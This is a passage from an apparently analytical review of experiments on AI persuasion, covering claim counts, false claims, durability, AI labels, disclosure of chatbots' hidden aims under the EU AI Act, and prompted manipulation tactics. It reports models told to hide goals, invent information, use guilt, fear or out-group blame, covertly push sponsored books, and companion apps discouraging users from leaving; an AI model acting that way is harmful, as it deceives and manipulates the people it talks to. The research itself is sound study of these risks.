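| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

None of the individual estimates for human persuaders exceeded the AI average. Among people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. The coached debaters improved on their earlier performance by about a point, which could easily be due to chance.

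The most informative condition limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the unrestricted AI had averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. Under the limit, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6). These conversations went on for as many turns as before, so the AI hadn't simply lost people's attention.

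Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship held among the humans alone, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Jillian Fisher, an expert on AI and society at the University of Washington, had called it an open question why facts make chatbots, but not humans, more persuasive, in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. These results suggest that facts make humans more persuasive too, but that humans can't type enough of them to match chatbots.

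The fit used a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the number of claims produces the same gain. Going from 3 claims to 6 adds as much as going from 20 to 40, and one more claim adds very little when a chatbot already makes 37.

The tie between the coached debaters and the slowed AI fits the theory less well than it first appears to. Coaching raised the debaters' output by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The slowed AI made about 12, so it should have won clearly if the number of claims were all that mattered. In an analysis that adjusted for the number of claims and included the slowed AI, humans came out 1.4 points ahead (interval −0.1 to 3.0). The debaters may have chosen better claims, tailored them better to the person, or been more likeable. Slowing the AI also changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the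 comparison can't show that the AI lost its lead because it made fewer claims.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that models were more persuasive than humans by only 0.02 standard deviations, which was not significant. The search ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the twelve estimates came from single messages of under 200 words, which are too short for a model to benefit much from its speed. The studies' results also varied more than chance would explain. I don't think the meta-analysis contradicts the findings above. I read it as showing that AI has no built-in advantage when it writes no more than a human would, which is roughly what the slowed AI showed.

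### When the claims are false

The 2025 experiments linked persuasion to inaccurate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers (the correlation was 0.84). Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use information, the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. The reward model and OpenAI's retraining of GPT-4o also lowered accuracy while raising persuasion. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on this study and Lin's, Vargiu and Nai (2025) add that chatbots got facts wrong more often when supporting right-wing positions.

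The researchers also selected the 500 conversations that their analysis predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points and contained an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average conversation overall had 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. The selected conversations therefore had about 15 or 16 true claims and 6 or 7 false ones, compared with about 5 true claims and 1 false one in the average conversation. Because both kinds of claim increased, it is hard to tell whether the false ones contributed to the shift in opinion.

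In one arm of the second experiment, the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model, to make information up. It was 0.73 points less persuasive than the same model with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be chance. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, so this comparison is weak evidence that lying doesn't help, though people often cite it as such. Better evidence comes from all the conditions together, where the number of inaccurate claims had no significant positive association with persuasion in any of the experiments once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

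False claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. In the debater experiments, too, true and false claims had similar associations with persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted 75% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 89% for the number of all claims. Listeners were also very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of just 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims contributed as much as true ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot.

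Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand used AI conversations in 2024 to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Hackenburg and colleagues note that Costello and others have since shown that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. A fact-heavy conversation can apparently lead a person towards the truth or away from it, and the person is poorly placed to tell which.

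### From opinions to signatures and donations

The results so far all concern what people say they believe. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same methods change what people do. Models tried to persuade UK adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the campaign. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

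Conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. But the conditions that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the first study's 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing was 0.05. With only 15 data points, that estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a moderate correlation in either direction.

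The comparison of prompts is stronger evidence. In the first study, telling the model to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for other prompts. On signing, it did no better than the others (12 percentage points against 13). In the second study, the information prompt was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures:

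| Strategy | Gain in signing (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any mix of the other strategies, chosen by the model | 23.7 |
| Helping the person plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
| Building up from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 |

How much people felt they had learned strongly predicted how much their attitudes changed (a correlation of 0.87 across conditions in the first study), but it didn't predict whether they signed.

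Attitudes also moved mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. Someone who already favours disarmament doesn't need to hear many claims about warheads before signing, and may only need to be asked. Even the weakest strategy had a large effect on signing, so the choice of argument may matter less for action than getting people to have the conversation at all.

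The last of the debater experiments complicates this. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, and gave each listener a £1 bonus to keep or donate to the charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average and the canvassers by 6.6. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so facts may move people to act when they describe the results of the action rather than the general issue. But the experiment tested only one AI strategy, so it can't show how much the facts contributed. Listeners also rated the AI above the canvassers on everything the researchers asked about, including the information it gave and the emotion it stirred up.

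### How long the change lasts

One month after the first of the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on attitudes remained. The debater study went much further. In September 2026 its authors asked 2,782 of the listeners for their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations:

| | Straight after | 5 to 10 months later | Interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
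| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

About 14% of the AI's effect remained. The effect on donations had disappeared by the time the researchers offered people a second £1, four and a half months later.

A shift of 1.9 points most of a year after a single conversation of about 15 minutes is still surprising, and politeness to the researchers doesn't easily explain it. But it is much smaller than the 12.9 points that headlines tend to report, and none of these experiments shows whether repeated conversations would have a larger combined effect or keep the first effect from fading.

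### Three explanations for the number of claims

A dozen extra claims could change someone's mind in at least three ways. The person may weigh each claim and move a little with each one. A longer list is also more likely to include a claim that happens to matter to that person. Or the person may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. In the last section's terms, weighing each claim is the central route, and judging the case by the number of claims relies on a peripheral cue. Responding to the one claim that matters is closer to the central route but depends on luck. Hackenburg and colleagues mention all three explanations in the debater study and say their data can't separate them.

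Whether people weigh claims or only count them affects how much persuasion depends on the quality of a model's output rather than its framing. If they weigh claims, a model will become more persuasive by finding better evidence or by inventing evidence well. If they only count claims, a much worse model could be nearly as persuasive by continuing to produce them.

**Durability** should help decide between the explanations, because attitudes formed from cues should fade sooner. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the human persuaders did, even though its long, instant replies gave listeners less chance to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as some evidence against shallow processing, but the evidence is weak. The human effect had shrunk until it was indistinguishable from zero, so its surviving share could be almost anything from nothing to a quarter.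 Also, no theory predicts how much of a carefully reasoned change should survive ten months. Forty per cent after one month seems too durable for a pure cue effect and too fragile for a conviction that people had worked through, but that is only an impression.

Ratings of argument strength are some evidence that listeners weigh the arguments, but they are not conclusive. When the researchers slowed the AI, listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each dropped by about 11.8 points out of 100. Their sense of being understood and their enjoyment dropped by only 6 or 7 points, and they found the AI more human-like. So people noticed a loss of content more than a loss of warmth. But a person who takes length as a sign of strength will also rate a longer case as stronger, and someone who has just changed their mind may rate the arguments highly for that reason alone.

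The accuracy results rule out the possibility that people weigh claims by checking them against what they know and discarding the bad ones. People may still weigh claims at face value, in which case false claims would persuade as well as true ones. The result would be the same if people simply counted claims, since a false claim adds as much to the count as a true one.

The explanation based on fit has a simple mathematical form. If each claim has an independent chance *p* of being one that matters to the listener, the chance that at least one of *n* claims will do so is

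1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 5%, 12 claims give a 46% chance and 37 claims give an 85% chance. Each further claim adds less than the one before, which is consistent with the logarithmic pattern in the debater study. The other explanations also fit this pattern, since people may get tired of weighing claims and may not notice the difference between a long list and a very long one.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's own explanations of their views, which added less than half a point to the models' persuasive effect. If persuasion depended mainly on how well claims fit the listener, this information should have helped more, because a model could use it to leave out claims that wouldn't persuade that person. Either fit matters little, or people's stated reasons are a poor guide to what would change their minds.

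*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that chatbots succeed by working out what the listener cares about. In the study, OpenAI's o3 model and human volunteers played a game in which the persuader had to steer a target towards one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. When the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts, and o3 had to discover its values by asking, o3 did no better than chance, while humans did moderately well. Yet o3 was better than the human players at persuading human targets, most clearly when it could see the target's values from the start. This counts against deliberate tailoring, but leaves open the possibility that a chatbot makes 37 claims without knowing which will persuade the listener, and one of them does.

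In the debater experiments, the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. People with little knowledge should rely more on length as a cue, but most of the claims will also be new to them.

I think counting can't fully explain these results. The reward model gained far more than its extra claims could account for, and the debaters matched an AI that made more than twice as many claims. Which claims a persuader makes, or how they make them, also seems to matter. The evidence hardly helps to choose between weighing and fit.

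### An experiment that would separate them

To separate the explanations, a researcher would have to independently vary the number of claims, their strength and the listener's stake in the issue. For example, a chatbot could argue for a new parking charge using either 5 claims or 30. The claims would be either strong or weak, and the charge would apply either in the listener's town next year or in a distant town in ten years.

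| Explanation | Adding strong claims | Adding weak claims | When the listener has more at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| People weigh the claims | Raises persuasion | Adds little, or backfires | Strength matters more |
| One claim fits the listener | Raises persuasion, then levels off | Adds little | Five well-chosen claims do as well as thirty |
| People count the claims | Raises persuasion | Raises persuasion as much | The number matters less |

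The column for weak claims is the most useful, because only counting predicts that thirty weak claims will be clearly more persuasive than five. Testing fit requires an extra group. The researcher would ask people beforehand which considerations matter most to them, then give some of them five claims chosen to match. Everyone would read the same number of words in the same time, with neutral background filling out the shorter lists. Otherwise, length and speed would vary along with the claims, as they did for the slowed AI. A follow-up after a month would show whether the change produced by many weak claims fades first.

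New experiments could avoid the circular definition of strength in the older ones by having specialists judge how far each claim, if true, would support the charge. They should vary the truth of the claims separately, so that some strong claims are false and some weak ones are true.

All of this is feasible. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for where people started. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point interaction among the three factors would then require about 1,570 people in each of the eight groups, or some 12,500 in all, before adding the group with matched claims. The debater study alone involved 18,978 conversations.

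The 1984 experiment with nine or three arguments had much the same design, but it used students and written messages. No one appears to have run it with a chatbot.

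## Experiments that vary who is said to be speaking and why

Labeling a message or chatbot as AI has made little difference to persuasion in most experiments that change only what people learn about the source. Telling people about the speaker's purpose or political loyalties has made more difference, though not in every setting.

### An AI author or a human one

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani et al., 2025) reports an experiment from July 2024 in which 1,601 Americans each read a message GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. The rise was about one point smaller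 with the AI label than with the human label (interval −2.89 to 0.80), and almost the same with the AI label as with no label (a difference of 0.11, interval −1.73 to 1.96). Around nine in ten participants believed the label they saw, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

The comparison with no label matters more for a labelling law, because human writing would normally carry no label. In that comparison, the data are hard to reconcile with a penalty of more than about 1.7 points. They are compatible with a larger penalty relative to the human expert label, especially among older people, who responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

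Both labels claimed expertise, so the experiment can't show how much that claim affected readers. Most readers had little personal stake in student-athletes' pay, and theories of persuasion predict that such readers will rely on a source's expertise. They could have done so equally under either label, which could explain the null result. Gallegos and colleagues suggest another reason: logical, fact-based writing seems credible whoever wrote it. They expect an AI label to matter more on messages that sound personal.

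In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Participants' confidence in their belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups.

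Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another. It favoured the model without the label by about 518,000 to 1. The other model had six extra terms, covering the label, the chatbot's tone and their interactions, and the calculation penalised it for all of them, so the ratio isn't the odds against a label effect. The word "expert" was also ambiguous. Only 45% of the people in the group given that label clearly wrote about the speaker as a human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI. Leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

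Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot reduced belief in a conspiracy theory more when it was labelled as a human than as an AI. They had expected the AI label to work better because people would feel less judged by a machine. Their 554 participants had negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Claude Sonnet 4 argued with some of them as an AI and with others as a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, using artificial delays and occasional spelling mistakes to seem human. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and by about 12.9 with a human one.

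That gap is probably too large. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which was about a third of the human-label group, and the AI-label group had no equivalent exclusion. If those 87 hadn't changed their minds at all, the average for the whole human-label group would have been

(182 × 12.9 + 87 × 0) / 269 ≈ 8.7 points

and the gap would have shrunk to less than two points. If they had moved as much as the AI-label group, it would have been about four. In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, people who suspected an AI changed their beliefs about as much as those who didn't, so four is the better guess.

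Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and this difference statistically accounted for much of the gap in persuasion. Ballot and colleagues think people may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study, particularly on health. A more mundane possible explanation is their method. To keep the messages alike, they rewrote the chatbot's replies in a human style in both groups, which made them less polite, and people may have found that bluntness odd from an AI. Still, Boissin and colleagues cite a working paper in which corrections of false claims were also more persuasive when attributed to a human expert. An AI that passes for a person may be a few points more persuasive on some subjects.

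### Why headlines respond differently

AI labels reduce belief in headlines. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, participants saw 16 news headlines laid out as Facebook posts, with a picture but no news outlet. Half were true and half false, and ChatGPT had written half of them. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points, while the label "False" lowered them by 9.33. The AI label lowered ratings whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a human or AI had written them.

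In the second experiment, some participants got an explanation of the label. The label had no significant effect when they learned that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. It reduced belief when they learned that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, or when they got no explanation. People apparently take "AI-generated" to mean that no human was involved.

A headline makes a claim and gives almost no reason to believe it. If no outlet is named, readers have to guess whether anyone checked the story, and an AI label is directly relevant to that guess. An argument for paying student-athletes gives reasons that readers can judge without knowing who wrote them. The two tasks also require different judgements, because someone can doubt a figure in the argument and still come to support the policy for another reason.

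The difference in judgements can't be the whole explanation, because Gallegos and colleagues also asked how accurate the messages were and whether people would share them, and the labels made no significant difference to those answers either. The amount of content seems a more likely cause. The size of the effect also matters, since an experiment with one message per person could easily miss an effect as small as the one on headlines.

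### Revealing the purpose

A label that names the speaker doesn't show people what the speaker wants. In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright called what people know about persuaders' aims and tactics "persuasion knowledge". People use this knowledge to recognise and cope with attempts to influence them. On this account, a disclosure helps people resist if it reveals an aim they hadn't recognised, and does little if the aim was already obvious.

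Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested both kinds of disclosure in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In late July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies for two to six turns. The chatbot used the information prompt from the 2025 experiments, which tells the model to argue from facts and hide its goal. It couldn't adapt to the disclosure because it had no information about which one each person had seen.

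| What participants saw | Shift towards the chatbot's position (points) |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label saying the chatbot was an AI | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label was hard to miss. It appeared on a card that stayed up for at least ten seconds, then on banners above and below the chat. For the third group, the card added that the chatbot had been instructed to change the participant's opinion, named the position it would argue for, and quoted part of its prompt. The card also said that the chatbot had been instructed not to mention any of this.

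To show that the AI label really made little difference, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test. Where an ordinary test asks only whether the data rule out an effect of zero, an equivalence test asks whether they rule out every effect big enough to matter. The researchers chose 3.7 points in either direction as the limit before collecting any data. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the label's estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23. The distances from the two limits, in standard errors, were

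(0.06 + 3.7) / 1.23 ≈ 3.1 and (3.7 − 0.06) / 1.23 ≈ 3.0

Both are well above the roughly 1.65 that each test requires. The 3.7-point limit is debatable, since some people would call a three-point effect meaningful, but the data would have supported a limit as tight as 2.1 points.

The label gave people almost no new information, since between 98% and 99% of participants in every group, including the one with no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the people who saw no label remembered seeing one.

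Disclosing the aim and instructions reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone (interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was negative for all 60 policies. About a fifth of the people who saw this disclosure didn't recall it later, and the researchers estimate a reduction of 8.6 points among those who would recall the disclosure only if they were shown it.

People who saw the aim scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point measure of persuasion knowledge. They reported arguing back more in their heads, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, about twice the share in the other groups. They weren't significantly angrier, and they didn't rush to leave, since they sent slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure. These results suggest closer scrutiny of the arguments, but the researchers asked about scrutiny after asking about opinions,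 so people who had resisted may simply have described themselves as critical. The experiment also didn't vary the strength of the arguments, which would have helped show whether people read more closely or just marked down everything the chatbot wrote.

Some people may also have changed their minds without admitting it. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion may not want to report that it succeeded. Measuring opinions again later, or observing a real choice such as signing a petition, would help settle this.

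The disclosure also had several parts, and the experiment can't show which part worked. Learning that a chatbot is hiding its purpose may put people off more than learning what the purpose is. A notice saying only "this chatbot argues for the transport tax" might therefore have less effect than the full card. The researchers picked policies on which chatbots had been persuasive before, and tested one model with one style of argument. They also warn that people may stop noticing the disclosure after seeing it many times.

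The greatest practical difficulty is that the information has to come from whoever runs the chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the real instructions because they had set them. A campaign could write a misleading description, and it has reason to. An honest one would reduce its persuasive effect by about half, and participants who saw the aim also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

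### When a warning does less

Political loyalty also affects how people respond to a chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that the model's training data leaned towards sources from the opposing political side. The harshest version of this message included a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a leading politician from the opposing party.

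Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 with no warning and by 0.86 with the harshest warning, which is 28% less persuasion (interval 16% to 40%). The milder warning had a similar effect. A message that mentioned bias without saying which side it favoured left people significantly more open to persuasion than either partisan warning did. As in the UK experiment, people who had read the harshest warning argued back more. Most economists reject the beliefs being corrected, so here the warning protected misconceptions.

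Warnings have had less effect on shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked people to choose an e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored. When a chatbot was instructed to push the sponsored titles, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles near the top. Warning people that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelling those products "Sponsored", only reduced this to 55.5%. The drop wasn't statistically significant, although given the standard errors, the true reduction could be as large as 12 percentage points.

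This warning named a purpose but didn't work as well as the one about policies. One reason may be that a shopper has asked for a recommendation and has no position to defend. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so they were as likely as any others to suit the shopper, who lost little by ignoring the label. Many people didn't connect the label with bias. Even with the warning and labels, participants' accuracy at identifying the promoted books averaged 35%.

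In one condition, Salvi and colleagues also told the model to hide its intent. This made the promotion harder to detect but less effective (40.7% of participants chose a sponsored book), so a seller who wants to avoid notice may have to give up some sales.

In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people took part in two experiments on a writing assistant that offered slanted suggestions for completing their sentences. The opinions of people who used it moved towards the assistant's position, and warning them about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift. According to The Transmitter, most described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced". The suggestions also influenced people more when the assistant offered them than when people read them as plain text. Persuasion knowledge may be little help here, because people who have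 accepted a suggestion are partly reading their own essay and have no obvious speaker to distrust.

### What Article 50 requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page contains no duty to disclose what a chatbot is trying to achieve. Yet the Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list manipulation at scale among the risks that the transparency duties should reduce. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result suggests that an AI label won't reduce persuasion by much if everyone already recognises the chatbot as a chatbot.

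However, they tested the label where it could add the least. It should matter more when an AI passes for a person on the telephone or in a social media thread, where the exception for obvious cases also doesn't apply. If Ballot and colleagues are right, the label would remove an advantage that the AI gets from seeming human. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, says the exception should be read narrowly and gives maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

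The guidelines go a little further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating, by requiring them to disclose the person they act for. That is closer to revealing a purpose but may not be enough. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr presented the conversations in all three groups as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and the chatbot still moved people by about 13 points when its instructions stayed hidden.

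The guidelines exclude auto-completion from the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, so that duty wouldn't cover a slanted writing assistant of the kind that shifted people's opinions. They also exclude replies that an AI drafts and a human properly reviews and sends.

A separate rule requires a label on AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Readers who assume that no human checked the text labeled "AI-generated" under this rule would usually be right. The label could still make them doubt accurate articles, as it did with true headlines.

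Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose keeping the AI label and adding a disclosure of intent, modeled on EU rules that require political advertisements to name their sponsors. They want the disclosure to be binding and open to audit. An auditor could then compare a campaign's public description of its chatbot with the chatbot's actual instructions, at least for campaigns the auditor can identify.

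## Experiments on emotional pressure and repetition

A label can state a speaker's name and purpose, but other kinds of framing extend over a whole conversation or a month of posts. For example, a chatbot can make someone feel guilty for disagreeing, and a network of accounts can post the same claim every day. In a study Google DeepMind published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues tested emotional and social pressure in nine experiments with 10,101 people. They ran one experiment for each combination of three countries (Britain, the United States and India) and three subjects (public policy, finance and health).

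### Manipulating on request

Each participant began by giving an opinion from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, this was their support for a proposal such as letting police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they split an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments they chose between two invented supplements. They then learned more in one of three ways:

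- Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal (winning support for the proposal, for instance) and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics.
- Others talked to the same model with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. Its prompt told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- A control group turned over static cards that favoured one side.

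The researchers looked for eight tactics in the model's replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, sowing doubt about the person's surroundings (such as the news or the people they know), and sowing doubt about the person's perception. A reply counted as an appeal to fear only if it exaggerated or invented a danger.

The researchers measured propensity only in the policy experiments, where 30.3% of replies contained at least one of the tactics when the prompt asked for them and 8.8% did when it didn't. Every conversation had at least five exchanges. If each reply had the same independent chance of containing a tactic, the share of five-reply conversations with at least one would be

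1 − 0.697⁵ ≈ 84% and 1 − 0.912⁵ ≈ 37%

so the two groups had quite different experiences. The rates themselves are rough, because a language model did the counting. It matched experts on 95% of clear cases but matched human raters on only 57% of a harder set.

The researchers measured efficacy by four outcomes. People who started out neutral or on the model's side had "strengthened" their view if they moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. People who started on the other side had "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. The other two outcomes were actions, one a commitment in principle (such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser) and one a commitment of money (such as donating part of a bonus).

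The counts in the paper give these shares of people who flipped:

| Subject | Model told to manipulate | Model with a hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

The two chatbot groups differed significantly in only three of twelve comparisons across all subjects and outcomes. On policy, asking for tactics more than tripled how often they appeared but raised the share of people who flipped by about 3 percentage points. With about 500 people in each group, the interval for that difference runs from roughly −3 to 9, so the true effect may be larger than 3 points. Donation rates were nearly identical, at 14.7% in one group and 14.6% in the other.

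Two of the three significant differences were in health, where the model told to manipulate did better. Manipulation may explain this, but so may the weakness of the other health chatbot, which people found less knowledgeable (2.78 out of 5, against 3.32) and less helpful, and which did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model less engaging on health topics, and instructions to use tactics may have made it livelier. The two prompts may also have set different rules on honesty, since the paper describes a ban on deception only for the model with a hidden goal.

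In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants strengthened their views less often than British and American participants but were more likely to commit themselves or their money. Similarly, in the petition experiments, some strategies were better at changing attitudes and others were better at getting signatures.

### Fear, guilt and blame

Akbulut and colleagues also checked which tactics were associated with changes in belief or behavior. When the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs or act as it urged. When it maligned an out-group or sowed doubt about people's surroundings, people were more likely to change their beliefs.

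These are correlations, because the researchers randomised the prompts and not the tactics. A model may use guilt when someone is already resisting, in which case guilt would correlate with failure without causing it. The researchers also didn't correct for multiple testing. Eight tactics and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, although they left out the rarest tactics. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of 32 would look significant by chance. They also revised these results after finding an error in their data filtering.

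*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's public summary of the study, reports that certain tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes. It omits the finding that the two most familiar kinds of emotional pressure were associated with less change. King does caution that behaviour in a controlled experiment doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

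A smaller trial also found little benefit from adding tactics. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Each person consulted one of three chatbots: a neutral one, one with a hidden goal, or one with a hidden goal and a set of established psychological strategies. In the emotional dilemmas, people moved to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral chatbot, 42.3% with the hidden-goal chatbot and 41.5% with the one that also had strategies. In the financial dilemmas, they did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative chatbot. The paper gives two figures for the neutral chatbot in these dilemmas, 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results.

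The extra strategies may even have made the chatbot's hidden motive easier to notice. In the financial dilemmas, 28.9% of people who talked to the chatbot given strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those who talked to the one given only a hidden goal. With roughly 40 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the strategies. A model given only a hidden goal can also choose its own tactics, as the 8.8% rate in the DeepMind study shows, so neither study compares manipulation with no manipulation. They show that listing tactics in the prompt usually adds little to giving the model a goal and letting it argue.

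Models seem to rely mainly on reasons when nobody gives them a goal. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) took questions from Reddit and simulated 6,000 conversations between artificial users and five language models, some with instructions to persuade and some without. Without those instructions, the models appealed to logic in 68.9% of their replies, compared with 22.6% of highly rated human comments on the same posts. Models also cited evidence more often, by 11.2 percentage points. Humans appealed more often to negative emotion (by 10.3 points) and to testimony from non-experts (by 7.8). Some humans also used threats or time pressure, which were rare or absent in the models' replies. In conversations about mental health, however, 53.1% of the models' replies included encouragement.

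Poungpeth and colleagues suggest that this reliance on logic and evidence may help explain why models persuade people so well. That would fit the earlier finding that a prompt asking for information was more persuasive than prompts asking for storytelling or moral reframing. But the audit recorded only which techniques appeared, not whether anyone changed their mind. It also found a persuasive technique in 99.96% of the models' replies, which suggests that an ordinary explanation was enough to count as one. Popular Reddit comments are also a poor guide to how people argue when they are trying to persuade someone.

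Emotion can also affect how a person reads a message, regardless of its content. In 2020 Cameron Martel, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that, among 409 people, those in a more emotional state at the start were more inclined to believe fake news posts, but not real ones. In four further experiments with 3,884 people, they asked some participants to rely on emotion when judging headlines and others to rely on reason. Relying on emotion increased belief in the false headlines but not in the true ones. This fits the theories of persuasion, since careful thought reduces belief most in claims that don't hold up to it. However, the headlines weren't AI-made, and the researchers changed how people read the headlines, not the headlines themselves, so the experiments don't show that a more emotional headline is more believable.

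### Companion chatbots

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance, which creates more opportunities for emotional pressure than a debate about facial recognition does. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user and collected 200 replies to farewells from each of six popular apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no such replies.

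The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4 and say goodbye to it. The chatbot answered with one of six replies, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

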